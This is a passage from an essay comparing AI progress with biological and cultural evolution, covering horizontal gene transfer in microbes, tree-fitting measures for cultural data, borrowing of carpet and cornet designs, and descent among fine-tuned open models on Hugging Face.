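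Even when the search for better designs is automated, the variation can still be directed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, a language model writes each new version of the coding agent. Variation would also be directed if AIs took over most AI research, so a forecaster would have to guess what they would invent. Byrnes's objection concerns how an AI is created, not whether a rival could copy it.

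In the exchange *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, writers argue over whether the comparison has ever helped anyone predict anything about neural networks. One participant lists parallels. A network can fit its training examples too closely and fail elsewhere, as a species can adapt to one habitat and do badly in others. A network trained on a second task may lose its skill at the first, as species lose organs they no longer use. The main critic replies that finding matches afterwards is weak evidence of predictive power, and that knowing a little about neural networks makes the analogy unnecessary. He also thinks the brain is a better analogy, because it has inspired several successful methods and he knows of no deep learning method inspired by evolution.

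The defender's best answer concerns the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each step of training. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds. More complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates, and the defender thinks someone clever could have used this to predict that developers would lower the learning rate. Nobody in the exchange cites anyone who did, and the critic's argument is stronger.

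In 2021, Anson Ho sorted the main comparisons into seven analogies and seven disanalogies, and scored his confidence in each classification out of five. The analogies include thresholds in ability and numbers of neurons. The disanalogies include energy use (scored 3), the order in which skills appear (1), and Christiano's point that evolution's selection pressures changed (4).

The most quantitative entry, on computing, uses AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimate that all of evolution, from the earliest animals to modern humans, took about 10^41 calculations. The largest AI training runs in 2021 used about 10^24, which is 10^17 times fewer. Ho treats the higher figure as a rough upper limit on what general AI would require, since undirected evolution produced human intelligence with that much. A limit so far above 2021 training runs does little to narrow down when general AI will arrive. Cotra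 gave this method only a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

Ho's fourteen entries are about how fast AI might improve, and none concerns transmission between lineages. The closest is cumulative culture, where he considers how a species might progress rapidly once its members begin to learn from each other as well as alone. He also notes that people can duplicate an AI far more easily than a brain. But he does not consider whether one developer's advance would reach another's models. At any speed of improvement he discusses, one developer might or might not pull ahead of another.

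Ho concludes that comparisons with evolution are more reliable as arguments that something is possible than as measurements. That seems right, and it applies to both branching and borrowing. People can't use either pattern to predict what engineers will invent. But they can find out how far inventions spread without first deciding whether culture is Darwinian.

### The factual questions that remain

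- **How often do separate biological lineages exchange genes?** Gould thought it very rare, at least among animals, and Gray and colleagues disagreed.
- **How much of culture and technology is borrowed, and how long does borrowing take?** Hanson's case needs borrowing to be common and fairly quick, but Deming's methods spread slowly.
- **Which parts of an AI can pass to an unrelated one?** Yudkowsky expected very few in 2008, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect many.
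- **Do rivals copy advances faster than the leader makes new ones?** Hanson expects copying to keep up, and Yudkowsky expects improvement to outrun it.
- **Does more sharing speed up progress?** Hanson thinks it does, but Henrich sees a danger in copying too exactly.

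## How far biological evolution is a tree

Gould's claim that separate lineages almost never exchange genes is nearly true for animals. But most organisms are microbes, and genes often cross between their lineages. Biologists first sequenced whole microbial genomes in the 1990s, and they have argued since then over whether so much gene exchange leaves any family tree to find.

### How genes cross between microbes

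Bacteria have three main routes for horizontal gene transfer, the movement of genes between organisms other than from parent to offspring. Koonin and Wolf (2012), in *Evolution of microbes and viruses*, mention all three:

- In transformation, a cell takes in loose DNA from its surroundings and builds it into its own chromosome. Oswald Avery's team used this process in 1944 to show that genes consist of DNA.
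- In conjugation, DNA passes directly from one cell to another. Often the cause is a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that carries the genes for its own transfer and can take others along, such as genes for antibiotic resistance.
- In transduction, a virus that infects bacteria picks up genes in one cell and delivers them to the next.

Some microbes also release gene transfer agents, which look like viruses but carry random pieces of the cell's own DNA. Martin (2011), in *Early evolution without a tree of life*, contrasts this with people, who do not respond to stress by giving parts of their bodies to others.

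Most of these transfers happened long ago, so biologists infer them from gene trees, which they build by comparing versions of one gene in many species. If most genes put species C next to D, but one gene puts C next to B, then C may have acquired that gene from B's lineage. The slit drum in the earlier example showed the same pattern, and inferring a transfer from it has the same weakness. A common ancestor could have had two copies of the gene, with B and C keeping one copy and A and D the other. As *Phylogenetic reconciliation* explains, many combinations of duplication, transfer and loss can account for the same gene tree. Computer programs weigh these combinations against a tree of the species. Bremer, Knopp and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Realistic Gene Transfer to Gene Duplication Ratios Identify Different Roots* that nobody had checked the ratio of transfers to duplications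 these programs infer against independent estimates.

### What thousands of gene trees have in common

Puigbò, Wolf and Koonin (2009), in *Search for a 'Tree of Life' in the thicket*, built trees for 6,901 families of genes from 100 species. Of these species, 59 were bacteria and 41 were archaea, microbes that resemble bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Most of the families occurred in fewer than 20 of the species. Only 102 were nearly universal, found in more than 90 per cent of the species, and most of these help cells read genes and make proteins.

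To compare two trees, the researchers looked at their splits. Cutting any internal branch of a tree divides the species into two groups, as cutting the middle branch in the earlier example separates peoples A and B from C and D. Two trees agree on a split if both contain it. Some splits rest on better evidence than others, so the researchers gave each one a support value, which is the share of repeated analyses of randomly resampled data in which it appears. The distance between two trees is

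*D* = ½ × [1 − (*e*/*a*) × *x* + (*d*/*a*) × *y*]

Here *e* is the total support for the splits the trees share, *d* is the total for those they don't share, and *a* is the sum of the two. The average support is *x* for shared splits and *y* for the others. Suppose two trees share six splits with support of 0.9 and differ on four with support of 0.5. Their distance is about 0.24, but it would be 0.41 if the four also had support of 0.9. Weakly supported disagreements, which may be errors, therefore add less to the distance.

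A second measure, the inconsistency score, reflects how often a tree's splits are missing from the other trees. For the 102 nearly universal trees it was between 1.4 and 4.3 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for random trees of the same size. Few of the 102 were identical, and 44 per cent showed signs that a gene had crossed between bacteria and archaea. But the differences seemed to scatter at random around a single shape, as expected if different genes had crossed in different places. Of all 6,901 trees, 38 per cent were at least half similar to one of the nearly universal trees. When the researchers randomised those 102 trees, the figure fell to 0.5 per cent.

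The agreement was strongest for recent branchings. For the period when the main groups of bacteria and of archaea were separating, the full set of trees agreed little better than random ones, although it still kept bacteria apart from archaea. Genes may have moved so freely in that period that no tree existed, or the groups may have split in such quick succession that the order left little trace. When Puigbò and colleagues simulated a period of completely free gene exchange, the results matched the data only if that period came before the main groups separated. They therefore preferred rapid splitting as the explanation, though they doubted that anyone would ever establish the order of the deepest branches.

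Avni and Snir (2020), in *A New Phylogenomic Approach For Quantifying Horizontal Gene Transfer Trends in Prokaryotes*, tested the same 6,901 trees in another way. Four species can form only three different unrooted trees, so for each set of four they counted how many gene trees supported each possibility. In most sets, at least 60 per cent of the gene trees supported the same one, compared with the 33 per cent expected from an even split. They too concluded that there was a strong tree underneath the transfers, which were most frequent among bacteria and least frequent between bacteria and archaea.

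### The tree of one per cent

In 2006 a team published a tree of life that a computer had built from 31 universal proteins. Tal Dagan and William Martin immediately called it a "tree of 1%", because 31 genes are about 1 per cent of the roughly 3,000 in a typical microbe (Koonin 2016, *Horizontal gene transfer*). They argued that if a model describes only 1 per cent of the data, scientists should look for a better one. In his 2011 article, Martin accepts trees for plants and animals but wants biologists to describe microbial genomes with networks.

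Dagan and Martin's figure of 1 per cent is compatible with the agreement among thousands of gene trees. Suppose 100 genes pass down the same tree of species, and each crosses between lineages just once, at a different place. No gene then has exactly the same history as the species, but most of the genes still agree at any one fork. The 1 per cent is the share of genes used to build the 2006 tree, and doesn't measure how much can be learned from that tree about the other genes. Koonin reports that the shared shape of the nearly universal trees explains almost 40 per cent of the variation in shape among all the gene trees. He calls it a "statistical tree of life", meaning the strongest single trend, and concedes in *The Turbulent Network Dynamics of Microbial Evolution* (2015) that more than 60 per cent of the flow of genetic information does not follow it.

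*A rooted phylogeny resolves early bacterial evolution* (2021) reports similar figures for bacteria alone: 92 per cent of gene families show evidence of transfer, yet two-thirds of all gene transmissions were vertical. The first figure is so high because a family is counted even if it has had only one transfer. If each step in a family's history had a one-in-three chance of being horizontal, 91 per cent of families would show at least one transfer after six steps.

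Koonin and Wolf also find that about two-thirds of the signal is vertical in the nearly universal genes, but in the rest they find that about two-thirds comes from horizontal exchange. Part of the difference from the 2021 study may be that it counts individual steps, while Koonin and Wolf compare whole genomes, many of them separated by billions of years, which is long enough for even rare transfers to add up.

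### How quickly genes come and go

Koonin also argues that microbes gain and lose genes at a rate comparable to that of point mutation, the replacement of single letters of DNA. The data come from *Genomes in turmoil* (Puigbò, Lobkovsky and colleagues, 2014), which reconstructed the recent history of 35 groups of closely related microbes. In the time an average gene takes to change by one letter, the median group gained 8.3 gene families per genome and lost 26.4. The most changeable genomes gained and lost genes about 25 times as fast as the most stable.

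Whether these rates are comparable depends on the unit. In a genome of 3,000 genes, one changed letter per gene makes 3,000 point mutations, compared with about 35 gains and losses of whole gene families. But a gene is roughly 1,000 letters long, so the gains and losses alter more than ten times as much DNA.

More recently, Stepanauskas, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied microbes in the warm surface waters of the ocean in *Net rate of lateral gene transfer in marine prokaryoplankton*. They calculated that an average lineage acquires and keeps about 13 per cent of its genes by transfer every million years, mostly from close relatives. If every gene were equally likely to be replaced, transfer would replace about half of them in five million years, not much less than the time since humans and chimpanzees separated.

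Prokaryotic species differ widely in how many of their genes show signs of horizontal transfer. *A global survey of prokaryotic genomes* (Dmitrijeva, Tackmann and colleagues, 2024) examined 8,790 species and found such signs in an average of 42.5 per cent of a species' genes. The figure was 19.8 per cent for *Listeria monocytogenes*, which causes food poisoning, and 61.5 per cent for *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. Earlier studies had reported averages of 73 and 81 per cent, probably because they grouped genes more loosely and so detected older transfers.

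How often a gene transfers also depends on what it does. The most recent transfers in the survey included over three times the expected number of genes for resistance to several classes of antibiotic, while older transfers more often involved metabolism. *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer* (Burch, Romanchuk and colleagues, 2023) supports the idea that a gene transfers less easily when its protein has to work with many others. The ribosome is the large structure in which cells make proteins. Among the nearly universal genes in the 2009 study, none of those for ribosomal proteins appeared to have crossed between bacteria and archaea, while 83 per cent of those for one group of enzymes that also help to make proteins appeared to have done so.

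Transferred genes also do not necessarily last. In *The Fate of Horizontally Acquired Genes*, Mishra, Weit and Lercher (2026) studied transfers between phyla, the broadest groups of bacteria. Bacteria soon lost most of the genes they acquired, but the genes that survived these early losses lasted a long time. A few genomes accounted for most of the transfers.

### Why microbes need other microbes' genes

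A bacterium that divides passes on all its harmful mutations, and sometimes a new one. If the members of a population with the fewest harmful mutations all happen to die, the rest are unlikely to produce descendants with so few, because mutations that exactly undo earlier ones are very rare. The group with the next fewest then becomes the least mutated, until it too dies out. Biologists call this irreversible decline Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

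Takeuchi, Kaneko and Koonin (2013), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, modelled the process. In a population of *N* cells, the number with the fewest mutations tends towards

*n* = *N* × e^(−*U*/*s*)

where *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per cell in each generation and *s* is the proportion by which each one reduces fitness. With 100,000 cells, *s* at 0.01 and *U* at 0.046, about 1,000 cells are in the best group. If *U* rises to 0.069, only about 100 are, and chance can eliminate them much sooner.

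Transfer can replace a damaged gene with an intact one, even though loose DNA comes largely from dead cells, which on average carried more harmful mutations than living ones. Takeuchi and colleagues modelled the least favourable case they could, in which all the DNA came from dead cells and none from the fittest cells. Transfer still stopped the ratchet when it was frequent enough. A dead cell might have six damaged segments out of a hundred, so most of its DNA is sound. A random swap is more likely to harm a healthy cell than to help it, but occasionally one repairs a cell and restores the fittest group, which natural selection then favours.

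Koonin and Wolf cite experiments in which viruses and bacteria deteriorated as the theory predicts. They also mention *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects and has lost about 90 per cent of its ancestors' genes, although life inside a host may have made many of those genes unnecessary. None of this proves that microbes evolved transfer to escape the ratchet. Cells may take in DNA partly as food, and viruses and plasmids move other genes as they spread. But some bacteria have proteins that protect incoming DNA from digestion, which would make little sense if the DNA were only food.

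### Animals, hybrids and merged cells

Animals escape the ratchet through sex, which shuffles two parents' genes so that some offspring inherit fewer harmful mutations than either parent. The parents normally belong to the same species. To be inherited, a gene from outside the species has to reach an egg, a sperm or one of the cells that produce them, because a gene that enters a muscle cell dies with the animal.

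Saccone, Brancato and colleagues (2025), in *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*, describe horizontal gene transfer in multicellular organisms as rare but list some convincing cases. The coffee borer beetle has a bacterial gene that helps it feed on coffee berries, and mammals use genes from ancient viruses to form the placenta.

Hybridisation is a different exception because genes cross between lineages even though each hybrid inherits its genes vertically, from its parents. Designs crossed in a similar way when islanders married in from elsewhere. Hybridisation has added greatly to plant diversity, and some plants combine the full genomes of two species. It also occurred in our own lineage, and most people outside Africa inherited 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

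The largest exceptions are mergers of whole cells. The mitochondria that supply energy in animal and plant cells descend from bacteria that began living inside another microbe, and the chloroplasts of plants have a similar origin. Koonin says these mergers brought in hundreds, possibly thousands, of genes. He cites evidence that most of the bacterial genes in complex cells arrived in these two bursts, and that gene transfer fell sharply after the first.

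Biologists disagree about whether a merger breaks the tree. Martin thinks it does, because two lineages become one. *Darwin's goldmine is still open* argues that the tree of organisms survives because the host's line continues through its cell membrane, whatever the host has swallowed. Both descriptions fit the facts, but an account of where an organism's abilities came from has to include the swallowed lineage.

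### Which part of biology a comparison uses

The contrast between biology and technology is therefore too coarse. A forecaster who compares AI with evolution has to specify the organisms, genes and time span. A resistance gene may recently have crossed between distantly related bacteria whose ribosomes have exchanged no parts for billions of years. Two mammal species may exchange no useful genes in five million years, though both depend on mitochondria that came from a much older merger of two organisms.

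Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is near the vertical extreme, because it involves two species of animal, a few million years and a brain that depends on many genes working together. The barrier that Hanson saw between early humans and chimpanzees is typical of animals but not of life in general. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry started near the horizontal extreme, with genes that can help an unrelated bacterium as soon as they arrive. Biology cannot determine which case is the better guide to AI, because that depends on whether a developer's advance is more like a brain or a resistance gene.

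## How much of culture and technology is borrowed

People who expect AI advances to spread among rivals often assume that technology evolves mainly by borrowing. Kroeber and Gould said much the same about culture in general, and the writer Kevin Kelly goes further. Collins (2012), in *The evolution of cornets*, quotes him as saying that people can easily carry innovations from one line of technology to another, and reports his suggestion that no type of technology ever goes extinct. Researchers have tested such claims on words, baskets, carpets and musical instruments. The results vary so much between kinds of trait that a forecast can't safely start by assuming that culture either branches or blends.

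### How well a tree fits

The most common measure of fit is the retention index. Researchers first find the tree that needs the fewest changes to explain which lineages have which traits. They then compare three numbers:

- *S* is the number of changes that this tree needs.
- *G* is the number needed if all the lineages split from their ancestor at once, so that no branch explains a shared trait.
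- *M* is the smallest number possible, with every trait arising just once.

The index is (*G* − *S*)/(*G* − *M*). A value of 1 means that every trait fits the tree, and 0 means that the tree explains the traits no better than a tree with no branches would.

In the earlier example of four peoples, the true tree needed five changes because the borrowed drum did not fit it. Without branches it would need eight changes, and with a perfect fit it would need four, so the index is (8 − 5)/(8 − 4), or 0.75. The index measures only how well the traits agree with a tree, so a false tree can score higher than the true one. When C borrowed four traits from B instead of one, the false tree scored 0.57 and the true tree scored 0.43.

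The delta score measures how well data fit a tree without building one. It starts from the number of traits in which each pair of lineages differs. A and B differ in one trait, as do C and D, which gives a total of 2. The two other ways of pairing the four peoples give totals of 6 and 8. On a perfect tree the two larger totals are equal, because both pairings cross the middle branch twice. The delta score is the gap between the two larger totals divided by the gap between the largest and the smallest, here (8 − 6)/(8 − 2), or 0.33. Zero means a perfect tree, and 1 means the data support two different trees equally. For more than four lineages, researchers average the score over every set of four.

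A split network shows the same conflict as a picture. Three traits separate A and B from C and D, while the drum separates B and C from A and D. A tree can show only one of these divisions, but the network shows both as a rectangle three units long and one unit wide, with a people at each corner. A long, thin rectangle means the data are mostly tree-like, and a square means two trees have equal support.

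These networks show conflict in the data rather than the history behind it. Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021) warn in *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* that the inner junctions of a larger network do not represent ancestors. Other kinds of network do represent ancestors and the contacts between them, but programs can compare all the possibilities for only about five to ten lineages.

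### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many cases were independent. If ten neighbouring societies grow grain and pay taxes, but nine took both practices from the tenth, they provide one piece of evidence that grain leads to taxes, not ten. Anthropologists now use the term "Galton's problem" for the difficulty of telling whether societies resemble each other through descent, borrowing or independent invention.

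Measures of how well instruments fit a family tree do not show how much their makers borrowed. *African harps as units of cultural evolution* lists several reasons why similar instruments may not fit a tree. Makers may have borrowed from each other, worked with the same materials, or returned to an older form, or the researcher may have recorded a feature wrongly.

A word can look borrowed even when it was inherited. The Swedish word for "sun" is *sol*, as in Spanish, although Swedish is much more closely related to English. According to Evans and colleagues, the common ancestor of Swedish and English probably had two words for the sun. Swedish kept one and English kept the other, so the match with Spanish did not come from borrowing.

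The causes also tend to occur together, because neighbouring societies are often related and live in similar places. In 2002 Barry Hewlett and his colleagues tried to explain the distribution of 109 cultural attributes among 36 African ethnic groups. They linked 18 per cent of the attributes to descent, 11 per cent to borrowing and 4 per cent to local invention. Another 27 per cent fitted two of these explanations, and 32 per cent fitted none.

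Larger databases make it easier to tell borrowing from inheritance, because they include neighbours that are unrelated and relatives that live far apart. In *Geography is not destiny*, Chira, Gray and Botero (2024) used 1,094 mainland societies to test Jared Diamond's idea that innovations spread more easily across Eurasia because it runs from east to west. They compared pairs of societies on 67 traits, allowing for how closely their languages were related, how much the climate and terrain between them varied, and whether other neighbours had the same traits. Societies in similar environments were more likely to share traits, but Eurasia was not consistently more uniform than other continents. They treated clustering among neighbours as a sign of borrowing, but acknowledged that they could not know whether any had occurred.

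Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 societies on a tree of the world's languages and found that grain farming probably came before states. Many Indo-European societies have grain, states and writing, but they did not simply inherit all three from the first speakers of Indo-European. Treating recent borrowing as inheritance would date the origins of these traits too early. Opie and Atkinson therefore repeated their tests assuming that the ancestors of the ten largest language families had none of the traits. Most results barely changed, though the evidence linking taxation to writing weakened from very strong to strong. This check corrects the dates, but if several societies copied grain and taxation together from one neighbour, the model can still count them as separate cases.

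### Cultures and animals compared

In 2006 the anthropologists Mark Collard, Stephen Shennan and Jamshid Tehrani asked whether trees fit cultural data worse than biological data. Their cultural examples included Neolithic pottery, stone projectile points from prehistoric North America, Native American puberty rites and the beliefs of early Christian groups. Their biological examples covered animal DNA, anatomy and behaviour.

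| | Data sets | Average retention index | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 21 | 0.59 | 0.42 (customs of African societies) | 0.78 (body modification among the Nevada Shoshoni) |
| Biological | 21 | 0.61 | 0.35 (DNA of *Anolis* lizards) | 0.94 (duck DNA; bee behaviour) |

The difference between the averages was far too small to be statistically significant. This counts against the claim that blending has always dominated culture, but it does not show that cultures borrow as little as animals do, because two data sets can have the same index for different reasons. The lizards, for example, scored lower than any culture, presumably because the same positions in their DNA had mutated more than once and not because they had exchanged genes. The sample also left out bacteria, which exchange many genes, and modern industry, the kind of culture that matters most for AI.

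The anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and her colleagues raised the more basic objection that a program looking for the best tree cannot assess how much of history was not tree-like. Tehrani and Collard replied in *On the relationship between inter-individual cultural transmission and population-level cultural diversity* that the method does respond to borrowing. They said a tree fitted Californian baskets much worse than Turkmen carpets, as one would expect, since the Californian peoples traded and intermarried while the Turkmen tribes were mostly hostile to each other.

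They may have had another measure in mind, because the retention indices in the 2006 comparison rank the two crafts in the opposite order, with baskets at 0.71 and carpets at 0.44. People who trade mainly with their nearest neighbours can produce clusters that look like branches, as Murawaki's simulated dialects did. The index is therefore a weak guide to which of two cultures borrowed more, and studies that trace particular items are more informative.

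### Borrowed words

Linguists can often tell a borrowed word from an inherited one by its sounds, so they can count loans directly. Many of them believed that hunter-gatherers borrowed too many words for family trees of their languages to be informative. In *Does Lateral Transmission Obscure Inheritance in Hunter-Gatherer Languages?*, Bowern, Epps and colleagues (2011) tested this by tracing 204 basic words, such as those for "wind" and "small", in 122 languages of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers in northern Australia, north-west Amazonia, and California and the Great Basin.

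On average, 5.06 per cent of the words were borrowed. In half the languages, less than 2.5 per cent were, and the highest share was 48 per cent, in the Australian language Gurindji. A separate sample of 41 languages, mostly of farming peoples, averaged 10.24 per cent.

Close contact between languages does not always lead to borrowing words. In the Vaupés region of Amazonia, many people must marry someone who speaks a different language, so they grow up multilingual. Yet the Tukanoan languages there have borrowed at most 1 per cent of their basic words, because people disapprove of mixing languages. Grammatical patterns have still spread between languages, perhaps because speakers notice foreign words more readily than foreign grammar.

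Languages borrow basic words least, so these figures are a poor guide to borrowing in the rest of the vocabulary. Bowern and colleagues also found no clear origin for 28 per cent of the words. They doubted that many of these were unrecognized loans, since languages with more unexplained words did not have more known loans.

Grammar can have a different history from vocabulary. Evans and colleagues describe a study of Austronesian languages (spoken from Taiwan to Polynesia) in which grammatical features changed faster than basic words and had higher delta scores. The researchers thought more borrowing was the probable cause.

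### How much borrowing a tree can survive

In 2009, Simon Greenhill, Thomas Currie and Russell Gray used simulations to test how well evolutionary trees can be recovered when lineages borrow traits from each other. They generated artificial traits that evolved along two known trees and let the lineages borrow between 0 and 50 per cent of their traits every 1,000 years. They then tried to recover the original trees with Bayesian methods, which estimate how probable each tree is given the data. The recovered trees stayed close to the originals until borrowing reached about 15 per cent per 1,000 years.

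At that rate, if every trait is equally likely to be borrowed, about 56 per cent of traits will have crossed between lineages at least once after 5,000 years. The true tree can still be reconstructed because loans in many directions tend not to support any one false tree. Results were worse in simulations where a few lineages did most of the borrowing, or where the tree was lopsided and had short branches.

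The loan figures from Bowern and colleagues are cumulative totals, so they are not directly comparable with a rate per 1,000 years. Where loans have accumulated over more than 1,000 years, the rate is lower than the total, so most of these languages are well within the limit. Even Ritharrngu and Ngandi, two Australian languages that had exchanged many words, remained recognisable as members of different families.

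Using a language tree to study other customs is riskier. Charles Nunn and his colleagues concluded from simulations that researchers should do this only when they are almost certain that the customs were passed on vertically. Currie and his co-authors replied that Nunn's rates of borrowing were unrealistically high, and that tree methods had done no worse than ordinary regression. The second point is a modest defence, because ordinary regression ignores shared ancestry.

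Evans and colleagues recommend using independent evidence to decide, case by case, whether a language tree fits the history being studied. History and archaeology support the language tree for the spread of Austronesian speakers across the Pacific. But it would make no sense to reconstruct the history of Christianity on a tree of Indo-European languages, which is much older than the religion. They also warn that common statistical methods attribute to other causes only what descent can't explain. These methods may therefore count a custom as inherited when it actually spread quickly among related neighbours.

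*Can Bayesian phylogeography reconstruct migrations and expansions in linguistic evolution?* advises researchers to remove known loans before they build a tree. This makes sense for finding the tree, but the cleaned data can no longer show how much the languages borrowed.

### Carpets made for the family and for the market

Tehrani and Collard studied both how individual weavers learn and how tribes come to differ. Tehrani spent six months among tribal communities in south-western Iran and interviewed 62 weavers. All but two had learned their techniques entirely from their mothers, but more than half regularly exchanged designs with sisters, aunts, in-laws or friends. The weavers rarely met women from other tribes because they seldom travelled alone and usually married within the tribe.

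If this kept designs inside each tribe, a tree should fit the tribes' textiles well even though friends copied each other. Tehrani and Collard compared 122 techniques and designs across six tribes and obtained a retention index of 0.59. When they randomly shuffled the data 1,000 times, the index averaged 0.27 and never exceeded 0.36. As with the island canoe-builders, horizontal learning within groups had not led to much borrowing between them.

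Tehrani and Collard found no sign of extra borrowing in pile rug designs, which had an index of 0.59, the same as techniques. More borrowing had seemed likely because pile rugs are the most valuable textiles, and 42 of the weavers had made them for merchants, who supplied patterns to copy knot by knot.

Matthews, Tehrani and colleagues (2011), in *Testing for Divergent Transmission Histories among Cultural Characters*, reanalysed the same data and allowed the pile designs to have their own tree. By their estimate, the data were about 185 times as probable with two trees as with one. The new tree placed the Papi tribe further from three others that had sold rugs commercially for much longer. Matthews and colleagues think those three adopted popular urban designs from the same market. The index did not detect this borrowing because the tribes had borrowed the designs as a set, so the designs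 still fitted a tree, much as the four traits that C borrowed from B produced a neat but false tree.

The evidence comes from only 24 designs and one tribe's change of place, but it fits what is known about the trade. Merchants connected weavers in different tribes in a way that marriage and travel did not, but only through the goods that merchants wanted.

### Cornets and their copied parts

The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who has collected hundreds of cornets, tried to classify these small relatives of the trumpet as he would fossils. According to *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, he first drew a tree of 36 instruments based on 17 traits. The tree looked more like a bush, with the same new features appearing on many branches at about the same time.

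In about 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player's left hand a better grip. Other makers copied the change, including on cheaper models with an older kind of valve. They also copied Courtois's most popular cornet as a whole until it went out of fashion in about 1900. Modern makers have revived the deep bend in its tubing, using surviving information about the old instruments. Unlike the traits of an extinct animal, the features of an abandoned cornet design can return, because makers can copy them from old instruments, catalogues or patent drawings.

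Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets in 2007. They built one tree by grouping cornets by overall similarity and others by minimizing the number of changes, and used a third method to propose links between branches. They then added these links to the similarity tree and kept only those that at least one trait in the other trees supported. *Cornets* argues that nobody else could repeat the procedure.

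The original diagram may also have been bushy partly because the data included too few traits. A fully branched tree of 36 instruments has 34 internal branches, and 17 traits that each changed once could mark only half of them. The documented copying is therefore better evidence of borrowing than the shape of either diagram. In the same article, Tëmkin and Eldredge drew the history of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, as a tree, and Tëmkin and others later redrew it as a network.

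### Inventions with many mothers

An invention can combine parts from several sources, so Foster and Evans (2019), in *Promiscuous Inventions*, suggest looking for all its parents instead of forcing it onto one branch. Their simplest method works through the historical record, which for modern technology is far richer than the fossil record:

1. List the features of the new invention and remove any that had never appeared before.
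2. Find the earlier invention that shares the most of the remaining features, and count it as a parent.
3. Remove the features that this parent explains, and repeat until none remain.

An invention's "primary inheritance" is the largest share of its features that comes from any one parent. If this share is close to 100 per cent for most inventions in a field, descent dominates. Lower values suggest recombination of features from several parents.

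Suppose an analyst describes the programming language Java, which appeared in 1995, by six features. Four of them are in C++: the style of punctuation, classes, exception handling, and checks on data types before a program runs. The other two, automatic memory management and a "virtual machine" that lets the same program run on different computers, are in Smalltalk, an older language. The method counts C++ as the main parent and Smalltalk as the second, with a primary inheritance of 67 per cent.

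The answer depends on which features are listed. Smalltalk also has classes, but the method attributes Java's classes to C++ because it assigns as many features as possible to the first parent. Splitting the punctuation into five separate features would make Java look more like a direct descendant of C++. Fracchia and Lewontin raised this problem of units. Foster and Evans acknowledge that their method favours single parents, so finding many parents with it is fairly strong evidence of recombination. They also propose statistical models to estimate how uncertain each family history is, but they do not measure how common multiple parents are.

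### Why some traits cross and others stay

| Trait | Main route between lineages | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic words | Descent | A speaker needs words that others already understand |
| Austronesian grammar | Descent, with more borrowing than for basic words | Bilingual speakers can carry over patterns without using foreign words |
| Iranian weaving techniques | Descent | Girls learn them over several years, mostly from their mothers |
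| Commercial rug designs | Borrowing, in sets | Merchants distribute patterns to several tribes |
| Cornet designs | Borrowing | Rivals can buy an instrument and copy its parts |

Carpet designs are easier to copy than weaving techniques because they are visible in the finished carpet. Several weavers said that a skilled woman can memorise a new design just by looking at it, whereas girls take years to learn the techniques. Foster and Evans likewise think many techniques might take an outsider five years of apprenticeship to learn, not the five minutes Gould allowed.

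A part is also easier to borrow if it works without the rest of the design. Makers could move a cornet's bell without changing its valves. Resistance genes cross between bacteria more easily than ribosomal genes for a similar reason. Foster and Evans use the term "black boxing" for turning a group of parts into a unit that others can use without understanding what is inside. They suspect that black boxing speeds up recombination in modern technology more than anything else does.

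The borrower must also be compatible. Someone who has never learned basic calculus gains little from a book on advanced calculus. Such requirements can keep whole fields from borrowing from each other. Political borders can do the same, and they helped Soviet mathematics develop its own tradition. Technical merit does not always decide what spreads. In brass instruments, piston valves prevailed in France and Britain while German-speaking countries kept rotary valves, though both work equally well, and Eldredge calls the reason a mystery.

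Secrecy and law can delay borrowing even when the borrower has the skill to copy. In Eldredge's account, rivals quickly copied successful cornet features unless a patent protected them. But a patent also makes the design public and gives competitors a reason to find another way to do the same job. Two lineages may then have the same ability but different mechanisms, and anyone comparing only their abilities would wrongly conclude that one had borrowed from the other.

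None of these measures shows how long borrowing took. Courtois's left-hand bell succeeded almost immediately in Britain but caught on slowly in France, where he worked. It eventually became standard in both countries, so a count of borrowed features in 1900 would not reveal that French makers had taken much longer to adopt it.

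## How traits pass between AI models and developers

Cornet makers could buy a rival's instrument and copy one part of it. AI developers can copy a rival's whole product exactly if they can get the file of numbers that makes up the model. Otherwise they have to learn from the model's answers, published research or people who worked on it. Each channel carries different traits. Hanson asked what barrier would stop an advance from spreading, and for AI the barrier depends on the kind of advance.

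### Fine-tuning and the family trees of open models

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, is the closest thing in AI to vertical transmission. The new model starts with all its parent's weights, so it inherits the abilities its developer wants along with abilities and faults that nobody has noticed. Further training can damage some of the old abilities. To fine-tune a model, outsiders need its weights or a fine-tuning service that its owner runs, and the licence may limit what they do with the result.

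*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps this kind of descent on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, using the records of 1.86 million models. People who upload a model can tag it with its parent's name and how they changed it, so the researchers could build family trees from the tags without inferring descent from similarity. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's original has eighteen direct descendants, only two of which have descendants of their own. Some other families run to nearly 40 generations.

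Laufer and colleagues treated each model's record, which lists such things as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They compared records by counting shared terms, giving more weight to rare ones. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models with the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random changes would not produce. If each child changed a tenth of its traits at random, it would share 90 per cent of them with its parent and only about 81 per cent with its sibling. Siblings can be more alike than that only if they tend to change in the same direction.

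About 15 per cent of child models had a different licence from their parent, and most of these changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones, even where the original terms may have forbidden it. Long lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone, and documentation fell to about half its length. The same kind of directed change made the lamps in the earlier example so hard to forecast.

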